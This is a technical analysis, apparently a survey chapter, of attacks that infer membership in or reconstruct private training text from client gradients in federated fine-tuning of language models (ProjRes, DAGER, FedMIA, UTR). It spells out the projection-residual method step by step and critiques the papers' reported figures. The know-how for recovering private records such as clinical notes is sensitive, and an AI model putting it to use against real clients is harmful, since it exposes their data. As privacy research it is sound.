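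Now suppose that the gradients all have length 1 and that any two of them have the same cosine, ρ. For a member, u · vₓ is 1 + (b − 1)ρ, and for a non-member it is bρ. The gradient-difference scores become

member: 1 + 2(b − 1)ρ

non-member: 2bρ − 1

As the gradients become more alike, both scores grow, but the gap between them shrinks because it equals 2(1 − ρ). The table below shows the results for a batch of 16.

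| Cosine between gradients (ρ) | Gradient difference, member | Gradient difference, non-member | Cosine test, member | Cosine test, non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 15 | 0.729 | 0.686 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 27.8 | 0.952 | 0.945 |

A threshold of 27.9 would still work in the last row if every pair of gradients had a cosine of exactly 0.9, but real gradients vary. A non-member whose average cosine with the batch is 0.91 scores 28.1, which is higher than the member, and a non-member whose gradient is 1% longer than the others also scores higher than the member. When gradients are correlated, the score depends mostly on how typical a record is and how large its gradient is, and only slightly on membership.

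The results of these tests varied widely even on images. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the gradient-difference test had an AUC of 0.947 and the cosine test an AUC of 0.368, so members tended to score lower than non-members on the cosine test. The sign convention may explain this, because their formula compares vₓ with the client's parameter change, which in gradient descent points the opposite way from the gradient. They also noted that orthogonality depends heavily on the model's architecture and appears only after enough epochs of training.

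### Other clients as a baseline

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses updates from the other clients to estimate the scores a non-member would get. If only one hospital holds a patient's note, the other hospitals' updates show what the scores would be when the note is absent. The attack makes this comparison in each round.

1. The server computes the cosine between vₓ and every client's update. It can use the loss instead.
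2. It discards any other client whose value is more than three standard deviations above the average, in case that client also has the record. It then fits a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to the remaining values.
3. It computes how likely a value drawn from this distribution is to fall below the target client's value M.

With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the score for the round is

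score = Φ((M − μ)/σ)

If the other clients' cosines average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a target client with a cosine of 0.15 scores 0.994, and one with 0.11 scores 0.69. The attack averages these scores over all rounds. It assumes that the clients' data are similar enough for one client's updates to serve as a baseline for another's.

FedMIA's cosine version found 68.7% of the members of a ResNet-18's training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%, in experiments on CIFAR-100 with ten clients and 300 rounds. The plain cosine test found 5.5%, or 44.0% when averaged over the rounds.

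FedMIA should work better than the two tests of Li and colleagues when gradients are correlated. If all records push the model in roughly the same direction, the cosine between vₓ and every client's update rises by a similar amount, and subtracting the fitted mean removes most of the increase. In the last row of the table above, the baseline would be 0.945 and the member's value 0.952. The attack could still detect that difference if the other clients' cosines varied by much less than 0.007.

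Averaging over rounds causes a different problem in FedSGD, where it dilutes the target's score. If a client has 18 batches and the target is in one of them, the target might score 0.994 in that round but would average about 0.5 in the other 17, giving an overall score of about 0.53. The server can avoid this by scoring each round separately, but then it has only one noisy measurement.

### What changes with a pre-trained language model

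Deng and colleagues tested the loss, score-difference, score-ratio, cosine, gradient-difference, slope and FedMIA attacks on language models with adapters, and all of them did much worse than ProjRes. They attribute this to several features of federated fine-tuning. They measured some of these features but did not test which ones caused the attacks to fail.

Their measurements used BERT-Base on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The model had nearly converged after one epoch, whereas a small image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 needed more than twenty. Among 50 sentences, the cosine between the hidden vectors of different sentences was generally between 0.91 and 1. The gradients of different records also remained highly correlated, whereas in image models they become nearly orthogonal.

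#### Cost and the size of the update

Deng and colleagues attribute the attacks' low accuracy partly to the computing resources they need. Some attacks require shadow models, which the attacker trains on data of known membership to imitate the client's model. Training one on SST-2 took more than 50 times as much GPU memory as on CIFAR-10, which is a practical obstacle for attacks that use them. Deng and colleagues also list the slope method and FedMIA as needing shadow models, but neither trains any. In their measurements, FedMIA needed about 109 MB of memory beyond BERT-Base itself, the cosine test 82 MB and the loss tests less than 0.01 MB, so resource demands cannot explain these attacks' low accuracy. Such demands are a more serious problem for the attack network of Nasr and colleagues, which was not among the seven attacks tested.

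Deng and colleagues also argue that freezing most of the model leaves the attacker with fewer gradients to examine. They found that gradients from several layers together were more strongly related to the input than those from a single layer. But the number of parameters alone is unlikely to be the main problem for the cosine test. The rank-8 LoRA update described earlier has 294,912 entries, and two random vectors of that length have a typical cosine of about 0.002. For a batch of 16 with orthogonal gradients, a member's cosine would be 0.25, so members would still be easy to tell from non-members in a module of this size. Small modules would hurt the test mainly if their gradients were far from random, for instance if they all pointed in similar directions.

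#### Few repeated exposures

Fast convergence is a more plausible explanation, since most of the older attacks get stronger as the model trains repeatedly on the same records. Deng and colleagues usually attacked at round 50, with 30 clients and batches of 16. Each client had about 285 CoLA sentences, or 18 batches, so a client that worked through its data in order would have used each sentence about three times by then. On Yelp-tip, with some 44,000 comments per client, it would have used fewer than 2% of them. Loss and slope tests therefore have very little training history to use at round 50.

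But Deng and colleagues attacked BERT-Base with adapters at various points between 1 and 400 epochs of training on CoLA, and the AUCs of the older attacks generally fell as training went on. If few exposures were the main problem, the attacks should have improved, as they did for Zari and colleagues. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to signals such as the loss becoming less informative as the model converges. That may be true, but it is a different explanation from a lack of repetition, and it conflicts with the image experiments, where the attacks were strongest late in training. The loss test would also get worse if the non-members included sentences that the client had used in earlier batches, because long training lowers the loss on those sentences too.

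Deng and colleagues write that FedSGD prevents attackers from exploiting training dynamics, because each upload covers only the current batch. A server that stores the model from every round can still plot the target's loss or confidence over time, but each record influences only a few of those rounds, so the history contains a weaker signal.

#### Similar hidden vectors and correlated gradients

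The best-supported explanation is that the gradients are correlated, because this directly breaks the assumption behind the cosine and gradient-difference tests. Similar hidden vectors make such correlation more likely. For a single token, the gradient of a linear layer is the product of the hidden vector h that enters the layer and an error vector δ that comes back from the loss. The cosine between the gradients of two tokens is then

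cos(h, h′) × cos(δ, δ′)

When the first factor is at least 0.91, the gradients can be nearly orthogonal only if the error vectors are too. In a task with two labels, many records are likely to produce similar errors, and records with opposite labels may produce errors that point in roughly opposite directions. In either case, the cosine would be far from zero.

The same measurement is weaker evidence about loss-based attacks. Deng and colleagues argue that such similar hidden vectors make records hard to distinguish by their loss. However, a classifier learns to separate positive from negative reviews using these vectors, so small differences between them can produce large differences in loss. A simpler reason for the loss tests to fail is that in FedSGD the server fixes the model before the client trains on the batch.

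If correlated gradients are the main obstacle, FedMIA should hold up best, since its baseline removes much of what the clients' gradients have in common. It was the strongest of the older attacks on all four datasets with BERT-Base, but not on most of the tests with larger models. A direct test would vary the correlation between gradients while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Li and colleagues did something similar with image models. They increased overparameterisation without changing the architecture, and their attacks became more effective. Deng and colleagues did not run a comparable experiment on language models, so the relative importance of correlation, short training and small modules remains unknown.

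## The case that gradients give members away: the projection test

The attacks described so far compare losses or gradients, and comparing gradients works poorly when a task's records all produce gradients that point in similar directions. In the projection test, the server instead runs the target text through the model and takes the hidden vector that would enter the client's trainable layer. It then checks whether that vector is a weighted sum of the columns of the client's gradient. Under conditions set out below, a member passes this test exactly, because each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's hidden vectors.

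Unlike the earlier attacks, the test needs no label, because the server never computes the target's loss. It also does not depend on the model having memorised the record.

### What a linear layer's gradient contains

Consider an adapter's down-projection, the first trainable layer that a hidden vector meets. Suppose the batch has p tokens in total, and let their hidden vectors x₁ to x_p be the rows of a p × n matrix X. The layer computes

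Y = XW + b

Here W is an n × m matrix of weights, and the layer adds the bias b to every row. W is the transpose of the earlier W_down, because the tokens are now rows instead of columns.

Let G be the p × m matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to Y. (In the earlier discussion of LoRA, G was a weight gradient.) Row k of G is the error vector for token k, which shows how the loss responds to each of the layer's m outputs for that token. The weight W_ij affects only column j of Y, and it affects token k's entry there in proportion to X_ki. The chain rule therefore gives

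∂L/∂W_ij = X₁ᵢG₁ⱼ + X₂ᵢG₂ⱼ + … + X_pᵢG_pⱼ

or, for the whole matrix,

∇W = XᵀG

Column j of this gradient is G₁ⱼx₁ + G₂ⱼx₂ + … + G_pⱼx_p, a weighted sum of the batch's hidden vectors. The server does not know the weights, but it knows the sum contains only hidden vectors from the batch. If the client averages the loss over 16 records, every weight shrinks by a factor of 16 and the set of possible weighted sums stays the same. The server therefore does not need to rescale the gradient for this test, although it must for the gradient-difference test.

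The identity holds for any trainable linear layer, in an adapter or not. *FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) gives three conditions under which such a layer exposes its inputs: the client trains the layer, the layer receives vectors computed from private records, and the server sees its update. LoRA's A matrix and trainable attention matrices also meet these conditions. BitFit, which trains only biases, does not expose its inputs in this way, because the gradient for bᵢ is the sum of column i of G and contains no hidden vectors for the server to project onto.

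### An example with two tokens

Suppose a batch has two tokens with hidden vectors x₁ = (1, 0, 1) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1), and the layer has two outputs. Let the rows of G be (1, 2) and (1, −1). The columns of the gradient are then

c₁ = 1 × x₁ + 1 × x₂ = (1, 1, 2)

c₂ = 2 × x₁ − 1 × x₂ = (2, −1, 1)

The client sends the columns c₁ and c₂. Neither is one of its hidden vectors, but both hidden vectors are weighted sums of these columns, since x₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/3 and x₂ = (2c₁ − c₂)/3. Both therefore lie in the gradient span, which is the plane of all weighted sums of c₁ and c₂.

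To test a candidate vector, the server finds the closest point in this plane, called the projection, and subtracts it from the candidate to get the residual.

| Candidate | In the batch? | Projection | Residual | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | Yes | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Yes | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3, −2/3) | 2 |
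| (1, 1, 2) | No | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The last row is a false positive. The vector (1, 1, 2) was not an input, but it equals x₁ + x₂ and so lies in the plane. A residual of zero therefore proves only that the candidate is a weighted sum of the batch's vectors. To infer membership, the attacker also has to assume that texts outside the batch rarely produce such sums.

### When members pass and non-members fail

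Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, give the general condition. If G has rank p, meaning that no token's error vector is a weighted sum of the others', the gradient span equals the span of the batch's hidden vectors. One half of the proof is the identity itself, since every column of ∇W is a weighted sum of hidden vectors. For the other half, a p × m matrix of rank p has a right inverse, a matrix R with GR = I. Multiplying the gradient by R gives

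∇W R = XᵀGR = Xᵀ

so every hidden vector is a weighted sum of gradient columns. The server cannot compute R, because it does not know G, but it can test whether a vector is in the span without R.

G can have rank p only if p is at most m, so the layer needs at least as many outputs as the batch has tokens. The test also needs p to be less than n. With n or more hidden vectors, the span could fill the whole space, and then every candidate would pass.

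Deng and colleagues state the same limits on p but are less careful about the algebra. They write the gradient as the error matrix times X, without a transpose, but the dimensions they give don't allow multiplication in that order. They also state that the gradient's rank equals the smallest of n, p and m. This is only the maximum, and the rank may be lower if the error vectors are related.

If both rows of G in the example were (1, 2), the gradient's columns would be (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 4), and their span would shrink from a plane to a line. The member (1, 0, 1) would then have the residual (0.5, −0.5, 0), with an absolute sum of 1, and the test would miss it.

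Related errors are a plausible concern in classification because, with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the errors at the model's two outputs are always multiples of (1, −1). They take on different directions only as they pass back through the layers, which transform each token's error differently. Petrov and colleagues assume that full rank holds in practice, citing earlier experiments on fully connected layers. Their results on two-class tasks support this, because their attack could not recover whole batches if many tokens were missing from the span.

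When a client trains a model to predict the next token, the last token of each text serves only as a target, so it drops out of the gradient entirely and DAGER cannot recover it. In an adapter with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a token also drops out of column j if it makes output j negative.

The argument that non-members fail the test is less rigorous. Petrov and colleagues prove that a random vector has zero probability of lying in a span that does not fill the space, and Deng and colleagues rely on the same fact. But hidden vectors are not random, since a model computes them from text. Different texts can share words, openings or whole passages, and the theorem does not rule out the systematic matches that can result.

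### How DAGER recovers text

*DAGER* reconstructs a whole batch through a long series of membership tests, without starting from a candidate text. It mostly targets full fine-tuning, where the server receives gradients for the attention layers' query matrices.

1. The server computes an orthonormal basis for the span of the first attention layer's query gradient, using a singular value decomposition (SVD). It discards directions with singular values below a threshold, since these may contain only rounding error.
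2. It computes the input vector for every word in the vocabulary at every position, and keeps those within a small Euclidean distance of the span. This works because the vectors that enter the first attention layer depend only on the word and, in some models, its position.
3. It combines the surviving words into candidate sequences, runs them through the first layer, and tests the results against the gradient of the second attention layer.

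The last step is fastest in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, where a token's hidden vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The server can therefore confirm the first token, then the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000, recovering a ten-token text this way takes at most 500,000 tests, compared with up to 50,000¹⁰ if the server tested whole texts.

This weakens the earlier comparison between a gradient and a document's cryptographic fingerprint, because a fingerprint of the whole document doesn't show whether a guess is partly correct. With a gradient from a left-to-right model, the server can check each prefix of the text separately, so if it can recognise a text, it can also reconstruct it.

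In one test on GPT-2, with 32 texts and 391 tokens, the first-layer check reduced the possible starting words from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. The second-layer check then identified the correct 32. The false positives at the first layer may partly come from the way GPT-2 encodes position. It adds a vector for the word to a vector for the position, so if u(a, 1) is the sum for word a in position 1,

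u(a, 1) = u(a, 2) + u(b, 1) − u(b, 2)

If the batch has word a in position 2 and word b in both positions, word a also appears to be in position 1. GPT-2 normalises these vectors before the attention layer, so the equation is only approximate there, but it shows how the (1, 1, 2) problem can arise systematically.

Petrov and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in individual words from 0 to 100. On GPT-2 with batches of eight CoLA sentences, DAGER scored 100, while LAMP, an attack that searches for text with a matching gradient, scored 8.9. The gradient therefore contained the text, but LAMP's search failed to find it. The reconstruction experiment in *FedPETuning* relied on a similar search, so its low scores for small modules are weak evidence that the information was missing from their gradients.

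DAGER did almost as well on Llama-2 7B with batches of 128, scoring between 98.2 and 99.7 on three datasets. It did much worse on BERT, where every token's vector depends on the whole text, so the server cannot confirm one word at a time. With batches of eight, it scored 67.8 on CoLA and 37.1 on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, even though the attack examined up to 10 million sequences.

### ProjRes, step by step

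ProjRes is the version of the test that Deng and colleagues designed for membership inference. It uses one client's gradient from one round.

1. The server runs the target text x through the current model up to the adapter and records the hidden vector f(x).
2. It takes the client's gradient for the adapter's down-projection and forms the gradient span.
3. It projects f(x) onto the span.
4. It subtracts the projection from f(x) to obtain the residual.
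5. It adds up the absolute values of the residual's entries to obtain a single number, r.
6. It calls x a member if r is below a threshold τ.

For the projection, Deng and colleagues use a QR decomposition, which writes the gradient as QR, where the columns of Q are orthonormal and R is upper triangular. The projection is then

projection of f(x) = QQᵀf(x)

In the two-token example, the columns of Q are (1, 1, 2)/√6 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The non-member (1, 1, 0) has a component of 2/√6 along the first column and none along the second, so its projection is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), as in the table.

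The procedure Deng and colleagues describe has a gap. It solves for the weights with the inverse of R, which exists only if the gradient's columns are independent. With a batch of 120 tokens, the gradient for an adapter of width 384 has 384 columns but a rank of at most 120. An ordinary QR decomposition would fill the remaining columns of Q with directions unrelated to the batch. If the trainable matrix were square, Q would span the entire space and every text would pass the test. Their attack does work on square query matrices, so their code presumably discards the surplus directions, as DAGER does with its SVD.

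#### The size of the residual

Deng and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.01, or one chosen by testing texts known to be non-members, which the server can do with public text. With BERT-Base on CoLA, every threshold they tried from 0.0005 to 0.01 separated 100 members from 100 non-members perfectly. At 0.0001 the attack began to miss members, presumably because rounding error kept their residuals above the threshold. At 0.05 it wrongly flagged 15% of the non-members.

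That last figure is surprising because Deng and colleagues put the typical reconstruction error for a hidden vector of width 768 at about 100, or 0.13 per entry. If most non-members have residuals near 100, a residual below 0.05 is far outside the usual range, yet 15 of the 100 non-members had one. Deng and colleagues do not explain these cases. Those non-members may have resembled sentences in the batch, or the typical figure may not apply to this experiment. Either way, the margin around the threshold is much narrower for some texts than the average suggests.

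They chose the absolute sum because they expected it to accumulate many small differences that a Euclidean distance would suppress. They did not compare the two experimentally, and the choice probably matters little. A residual of 0.13 in each of 768 entries has an absolute sum of 100 and a Euclidean length of 3.6, about 28 times smaller. Rounding errors spread evenly over a member's vector would shrink by the same factor, so the separation would be just as clear with a different threshold. The two norms would rank texts differently only if some residuals were concentrated in a few entries.

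Hidden vectors are often very similar, which probably undermines the cosine test but is less of a problem for ProjRes. If a non-member's vector has a cosine of 0.91 with a vector in the batch, its residual can be up to 41% of its length. At a cosine of 0.99, the residual can still be up to 14%. Other vectors in the batch may reduce it further, but a member's residual is zero apart from rounding error. The test therefore has to distinguish a small residual from rounding error, which is feasible when the server can reproduce the client's calculation precisely.

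The test requires the server to reproduce the input to the attacked layer exactly. In FedSGD the server knows the parameters the client used, including those of adapters in earlier layers. But many models apply dropout during training, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. If the client's model does this before the attacked layer, the server's f(x) will differ from the vector that entered the gradient, and a member's residual will no longer be zero.

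#### What ProjRes adds to DAGER

ProjRes uses the same mathematical test as DAGER, which Deng and colleagues cite only as a study that used similar datasets. The change of norm and the switch from SVD to QR are minor. Its more important contribution is applying the test directly to a complete candidate text. This removes the search through the vocabulary, so the attack is practical on BERT and on deeper layers, where a hidden vector depends on many words. Deng and colleagues also tested the method on adapters and measured how well it separates members from non-members, which Petrov and colleagues did not do.

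The attack also takes little compute. On BERT-Base with CoLA, it took 0.44 seconds, compared with 0.07 for the cosine test, and needed almost no memory beyond the model itself. It was slower than the cosine test because it tested every layer separately. Deng and colleagues do not explain how they combined the layers' results.

Jiang and Shen provide some independent confirmation. While developing a defence, they ran ProjRes on BERT-Base and GPT-2 Large and found a clear gap between the residuals of members and non-members when clients used no defence.

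### Which vector stands for a sentence

A text with 20 tokens has 20 hidden vectors at each layer, but ProjRes tests only one. Deng and colleagues call this vector f(x) and do not specify whether it comes from a single token or is an average over several. The choice often makes no difference for members, since any hidden vector in the span passes and so does any average of such vectors, but it can determine whether the test works for non-members.

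In a left-to-right model, two texts that share their first k tokens have identical hidden vectors for those tokens at every layer. This makes the first token's vector a poor choice for f(x). Llama models normally begin every text with the same special marker, so if f(x) were the marker's vector, every text would pass the test whenever that vector was in the span. Deng and colleagues can't have used the first token, because their results on Llama were near-perfect. The last token's vector is a much better choice because it depends on the whole text.

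Clinical notes often share openings. If a hospital starts each note with a fixed header, the header tokens have the same hidden vectors for every patient. A test on one of these tokens would show only that some note with that header was in the batch. Averaging over all tokens would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the header tokens would add nothing to a non-member's residual and would therefore bring its average closer to the span.

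Even testing the last token fails when one text is the exact opening of another. For example, the batch might contain a finished note while the server tests an earlier draft that stops halfway. The draft's last token has the same hidden vector as the corresponding token in the finished note, so the draft can pass the test. Under Deng and colleagues' strict definition, that would be a false positive.

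BERT's attention runs in both directions, so after the first attention layer every token's vector depends on the whole text. Two texts that open the same way but end differently have different vectors even in the shared opening. Before that layer, each vector depends only on the token and its position, so a server that tested an adapter placed there could identify words but not sentences.

The classifier's design also affects which token to test. BERT classifiers usually read only a special token at the start of the text, and GPT-style classifiers usually read only the last token. If an adapter follows the final attention layer, only the token that the classifier reads can affect the loss through that adapter, so the rows of G for all other tokens are zero. A member's other tokens would then be missing from the span and could fail the test. The safest choice is the token that the classifier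 reads, because it contributes to the gradient at every layer.

### LoRA's two gradients

The projection test applies differently to LoRA's two matrices. Let x_k be token k's hidden vector, written as a column, and let δ_k be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted layer's output for that token. The gradient of the full weight matrix is then δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δ_px_pᵀ. Putting this into the earlier formulas for LoRA's gradients, and restoring the constant α/r, gives

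∂L/∂A = (α/r) [Bᵀδ₁x₁ᵀ + … + Bᵀδ_px_pᵀ]

∂L/∂B = (α/r) [δ₁(Ax₁)ᵀ + … + δ_p(Ax_p)ᵀ]

In LoRA, the rows of A's gradient are weighted sums of the original hidden vectors, so the server can use them exactly as it uses the gradient of an adapter's down-projection. The number of outputs, m, is the rank r. B's gradient combines only the compressed vectors Ax_k, which have r entries each.

A's gradient contains no information about the batch at the first step, because every term in it includes B, which normally starts at zero. The server could still compress the target's hidden vector with A and test whether the result lies in the span of the rows of B's gradient. But with r = 8, eight independent compressed vectors span the whole space, so every text passes.

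Starting B at zero gives only brief protection, because B moves away from zero after the first update. Petrov and colleagues note that A's gradient still has a reduced rank for the first few steps, so they trained Llama-3.1 8B for three epochs before attacking it. With a LoRA rank of 256 and batches of four film reviews, DAGER reached ROUGE scores of about 95. This shows that the test works on LoRA in practice, but at a rank much higher than 8 and with a small batch.

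If the client freezes A, as in the variant that Malekmohammadi and Farnadi studied, it sends only B's gradient throughout training. The server then never receives weighted sums of the original hidden vectors and can test only compressed versions of those vectors. Jiang and Shen base their defence on this observation.

### Reconstructing text from adapters

DAGER in its usual form cannot attack a client that trains only adapters, because it needs gradients from attention layers that such a client freezes. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to this case in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*. Their attack, UTR, runs the span test on two kinds of adapter.

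The first is an embedding adapter, which sits directly after the layer that turns words into vectors. The server tests every word in the vocabulary against this adapter's gradient to get an unordered set of words the client probably used. It joins these into candidate sentences and discards those with repeated words, bad grammar or little meaning. Finally, it runs each remaining candidate through the model and tests the resulting hidden vectors against the gradient of an adapter in a later layer. This check is essentially ProjRes applied to a sentence the server has guessed.

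Chen, Luo and colleagues build the span slightly differently, dividing each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. If only one token activates the neuron, the result is that token's hidden vector:

G₁ⱼx₁ / G₁ⱼ = x₁

They write that with several tokens the ratio is the sum of the hidden vectors, but it is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. In the example with two tokens, the bias gradients are 2 and 1, so the ratios are (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (2, −1, 1), whereas x₁ + x₂ is (1, 1, 2). The mistake does not affect the test, because dividing a column by a non-zero number leaves the span unchanged.

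UTR reconstructed batches of up to 128 short texts almost perfectly on Qwen2.5-7B with adapters half as wide as the model, although the experiments used only the model's first two layers. Its improvement over LAMP is harder to judge because the LAMP scores in the comparison match those that Petrov and colleagues reported for full fine-tuning, so they do not measure LAMP's performance on adapters. Several researchers worked on both UTR and ProjRes, so the papers are less independent than they appear.

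UTR's first stage depends on the embedding adapter, which many systems do not have. Houlsby and colleagues, for example, placed their adapters inside the model's layers, where each hidden vector already reflects the surrounding text. In a left-to-right model, the server could still try every token in the vocabulary as the next one and test each extended sequence against a layer adapter's gradient. In BERT, it would have to guess whole sentences. Leaving out the embedding adapter would make reconstruction harder, but it would not stop a server from testing a note it already has.

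## What the projection attack scored on text classification

A member's residual is exactly zero when the trainable layer is wide enough for the batch and the server can reproduce the client's calculation. Only experiments can show how often a text from outside the batch also has a residual close to zero. Deng and colleagues tested ProjRes and seven older attacks on four language models and four text-classification datasets.

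### The experiment

Deng and colleagues simulated 30 clients and split each dataset evenly and randomly among them. The clients trained a shared model with FedSGD, so in every round each client sent the gradient of one batch of 16 records. An adapter followed each Transformer layer, and the rest of the model stayed frozen. The adapters had a down-projection ratio of 2, so their inner width m was half the model's width n.

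In BERT-Base, these twelve adapters contain about 7.1 million parameters, 24 times as many as the rank-8 LoRA modules described earlier.

The server ran the attack at round 50. In each trial, it tested one record from the target client's current batch and one non-member. Each combination of model and dataset had 100 trials, for a total of 100 members and 100 non-members.

The baselines were the seven loss and gradient attacks described earlier. Unlike FedMIA and the slope test, ProjRes used only one client's gradient from a single round.

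### The AUCs

Each cell below gives the AUC of ProjRes, followed by the AUC of whichever rival did best in that cell.

| Model (width) | CoLA | Yelp-tip | SST-5 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (768) | 1.000 / 0.748 | 0.894 / 0.611 | 1.000 / 0.713 | 0.807 / 0.736 |
| GPT2-Large (1,280) | 1.000 / 0.696 | 0.880 / 0.558 | 1.000 / 0.720 | 0.819 / 0.657 |
| Llama3-8B (4,096) | 1.000 / 0.569 | 0.940 / 0.546 | 1.000 / 0.580 | 0.731 / 0.553 |
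| Qwen2.5-14B (5,120) | 1.000 / 0.593 | 0.933 / 0.543 | 1.000 / 0.584 | 0.867 / 0.662 |

ProjRes outscored every competing attack in all 16 cells. In the eight cells for CoLA and SST-5, each of the 100 members had a smaller residual than any of the 100 non-members, although a test of this size gives little information about very low false positive rates. Its smallest lead was 0.071, over FedMIA for BERT-Base on IMDB.

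The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 75.75% over earlier attacks. This is the relative gain for Llama3-8B on CoLA, where ProjRes had an AUC of 1.000 and the gradient-difference test had 0.569, a difference of 0.431. Relative gains exaggerate differences between AUCs because random guessing already scores 0.5, so a perfect attack would show a 100% gain over guessing. The paper also lists a gain of 36.60% for GPT2-Large on Yelp-tip, but the AUCs it reports, 0.880 and 0.558, give 57.7%.

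#### Differences between datasets

ProjRes did worst on IMDB. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, since a batch of long texts puts more hidden vectors into the same gradient.

The attack's AUC is lower on Yelp-tip than on SST-5, even though Yelp-tip's comments are shorter on average than SST-5's sentences. Deng and colleagues attribute this to padding, the blank tokens added to the shorter texts in a batch so that they all match the longest. Lengths vary more in Yelp-tip, where the longest comment has 113 tokens, compared with 52 for the longest sentence in SST-5. But blank tokens add to the gradient only if they affect the loss, and language models normally mask them to prevent that. Without padding, an average batch of 16 has about 180 tokens on Yelp-tip and 310 on SST-5, so Yelp-tip should be easier to attack, and the reason for its lower AUC is still unclear.

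Deng and colleagues also write that ProjRes performs better on Yelp-tip and IMDB as hidden vectors get wider, but the trend is loose at best. Llama3-8B's vectors are more than five times as wide as BERT-Base's, yet ProjRes had its lowest AUC in the table on Llama3-8B with IMDB.

#### The older attacks

Averaging each attack's AUC over the four datasets shows how the rivals compared with one another.

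| Attack | BERT-Base | GPT2-Large | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjRes | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.950 |
| FedMIA | 0.702 | 0.629 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| Cosine | 0.655 | 0.609 | 0.510 | 0.508 |
| Loss | 0.622 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.506 |
| Score ratio | 0.602 | 0.598 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Score difference | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.511 | 0.505 |
| Gradient difference | 0.566 | 0.554 | 0.546 | 0.571 |
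| Slope | 0.445 | 0.506 | 0.488 | 0.536 |

On the two largest models, the older attacks did little better than guessing. In a test of this size, luck typically moves a guessing attack's AUC by about 0.04, so the best of seven guessing attacks could easily reach 0.55. The older attacks' highest score was 0.662, for the slope test on Qwen2.5-14B with IMDB.

The slope test was also the only attack that did clearly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.385 for BERT-Base on SST-5. Reversing its scores would have given 0.615, so the history of the model's confidence contained some information about membership, but the test tended to score non-members higher than members.

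Deng and colleagues do not specify how they chose their non-members, but the loss test's results give a clue. By round 50, clients had gone through their CoLA and SST-5 data nearly three times, but had not finished a first pass through IMDB or Yelp-tip. The loss test did better on the datasets that clients had repeated. With BERT-Base, its AUC was 0.685 on CoLA and 0.700 on SST-5, compared with 0.561 on IMDB and 0.541 on Yelp-tip. GPT2-Large shows the same pattern.

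This result would be expected if the non-members were texts that no client had trained on. The model would already have been trained about twice on the members of a CoLA batch, which would lower their loss relative to the non-members. If the non-members had come from a client's earlier batches, their losses would have been low too, and the test would have come out near 0.5.

If so, the loss test was mostly detecting whether the clients had ever trained on a record, while ProjRes detected whether the record was in the current batch. The experiment would then leave out non-members that the client had used in an earlier round. ProjRes should still classify these records correctly, because the gradient contains only the current batch's hidden vectors, but a direct test would have been easy to run.

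### Training stage

ProjRes should work at any stage of training, because the identity ∇W = XᵀG holds for any values of the parameters. Jiang and Shen conclude that early stopping and other measures against overfitting cannot reliably remove the signal.

In the CoLA experiment where the older attacks weakened as training went on, ProjRes had an AUC of 1.0 at all seven stages Deng and colleagues tested, from epoch 1 to epoch 400. The result after one epoch matters most in practice, since fine-tuning a language model rarely takes more than a few epochs.

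On Yelp-tip, however, the AUC of ProjRes fell gradually from about epoch 20. Overfitting could in principle weaken the test, because once the model classifies a record almost perfectly, the record's error vector shrinks towards zero and its hidden vectors contribute very little to the gradient. Deng and colleagues think the adapter's activation function matters more. As training continues, more of the adapter's outputs stay switched off, and these add nothing to the gradient span.

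They repeated the experiment with LoRA, which has no activation function, and the attack performed more stably. This supports their explanation, since shrinking errors would affect LoRA too. The evidence is indirect, because LoRA and adapters also differ in other ways. Counting the active outputs would have been a more direct check.

### Position of the adapter

Deng and colleagues then added a single adapter to BERT-Base and tested it at each of the model's twelve layers. ProjRes had an AUC of 1.0 at every layer on both CoLA and Yelp-tip, except for a slightly lower AUC at the eleventh layer on Yelp-tip.

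Training only one adapter therefore gives a client little protection, whichever layer the adapter is in. In the main experiment, the server had gradients from adapters in all twelve layers, yet the attack scored only 0.894 on Yelp-tip, while one adapter was nearly always enough for a perfect score here. More gradients should not make the attack worse, because the server can ignore some of them. The two experiments may have attacked at different stages of training, or the rule for combining the layers' results may have been poor. For example, if a text had to pass in every layer, one bad layer would make the attack miss members.

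### Number of clients

The number of clients should not matter either, as long as the server sees each update separately. Other clients affect the target's gradient only through the shared model, which the server already has. By contrast, the baseline in Zhu et al.'s FedMIA would be based on only four values in a system with five clients.

Deng and colleagues tested ProjRes with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 clients, using BERT-Base on CoLA, and found that it worked equally well with each number. They attacked at round 20 instead of round 50 to save computing time.

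Dividing the same dataset among more clients also changed how often each client repeated its data. By round 20, each client had used less than a fifth of its sentences with five clients, but every sentence about seven times with 200. The stable results are further evidence that ProjRes does not depend on repetition.

### Memory and time

ProjRes reportedly uses at most 0.041 MB of memory beyond the model itself, while on GPT2-Large the cosine test needed 678 MB and FedMIA 903 MB. The ProjRes figures must leave something out, because the gradient of one BERT-Base adapter's down-projection takes up about 1.2 MB in 32-bit numbers. Even with that gradient included, ProjRes would use far less memory than the attacks that compute a gradient for the target.

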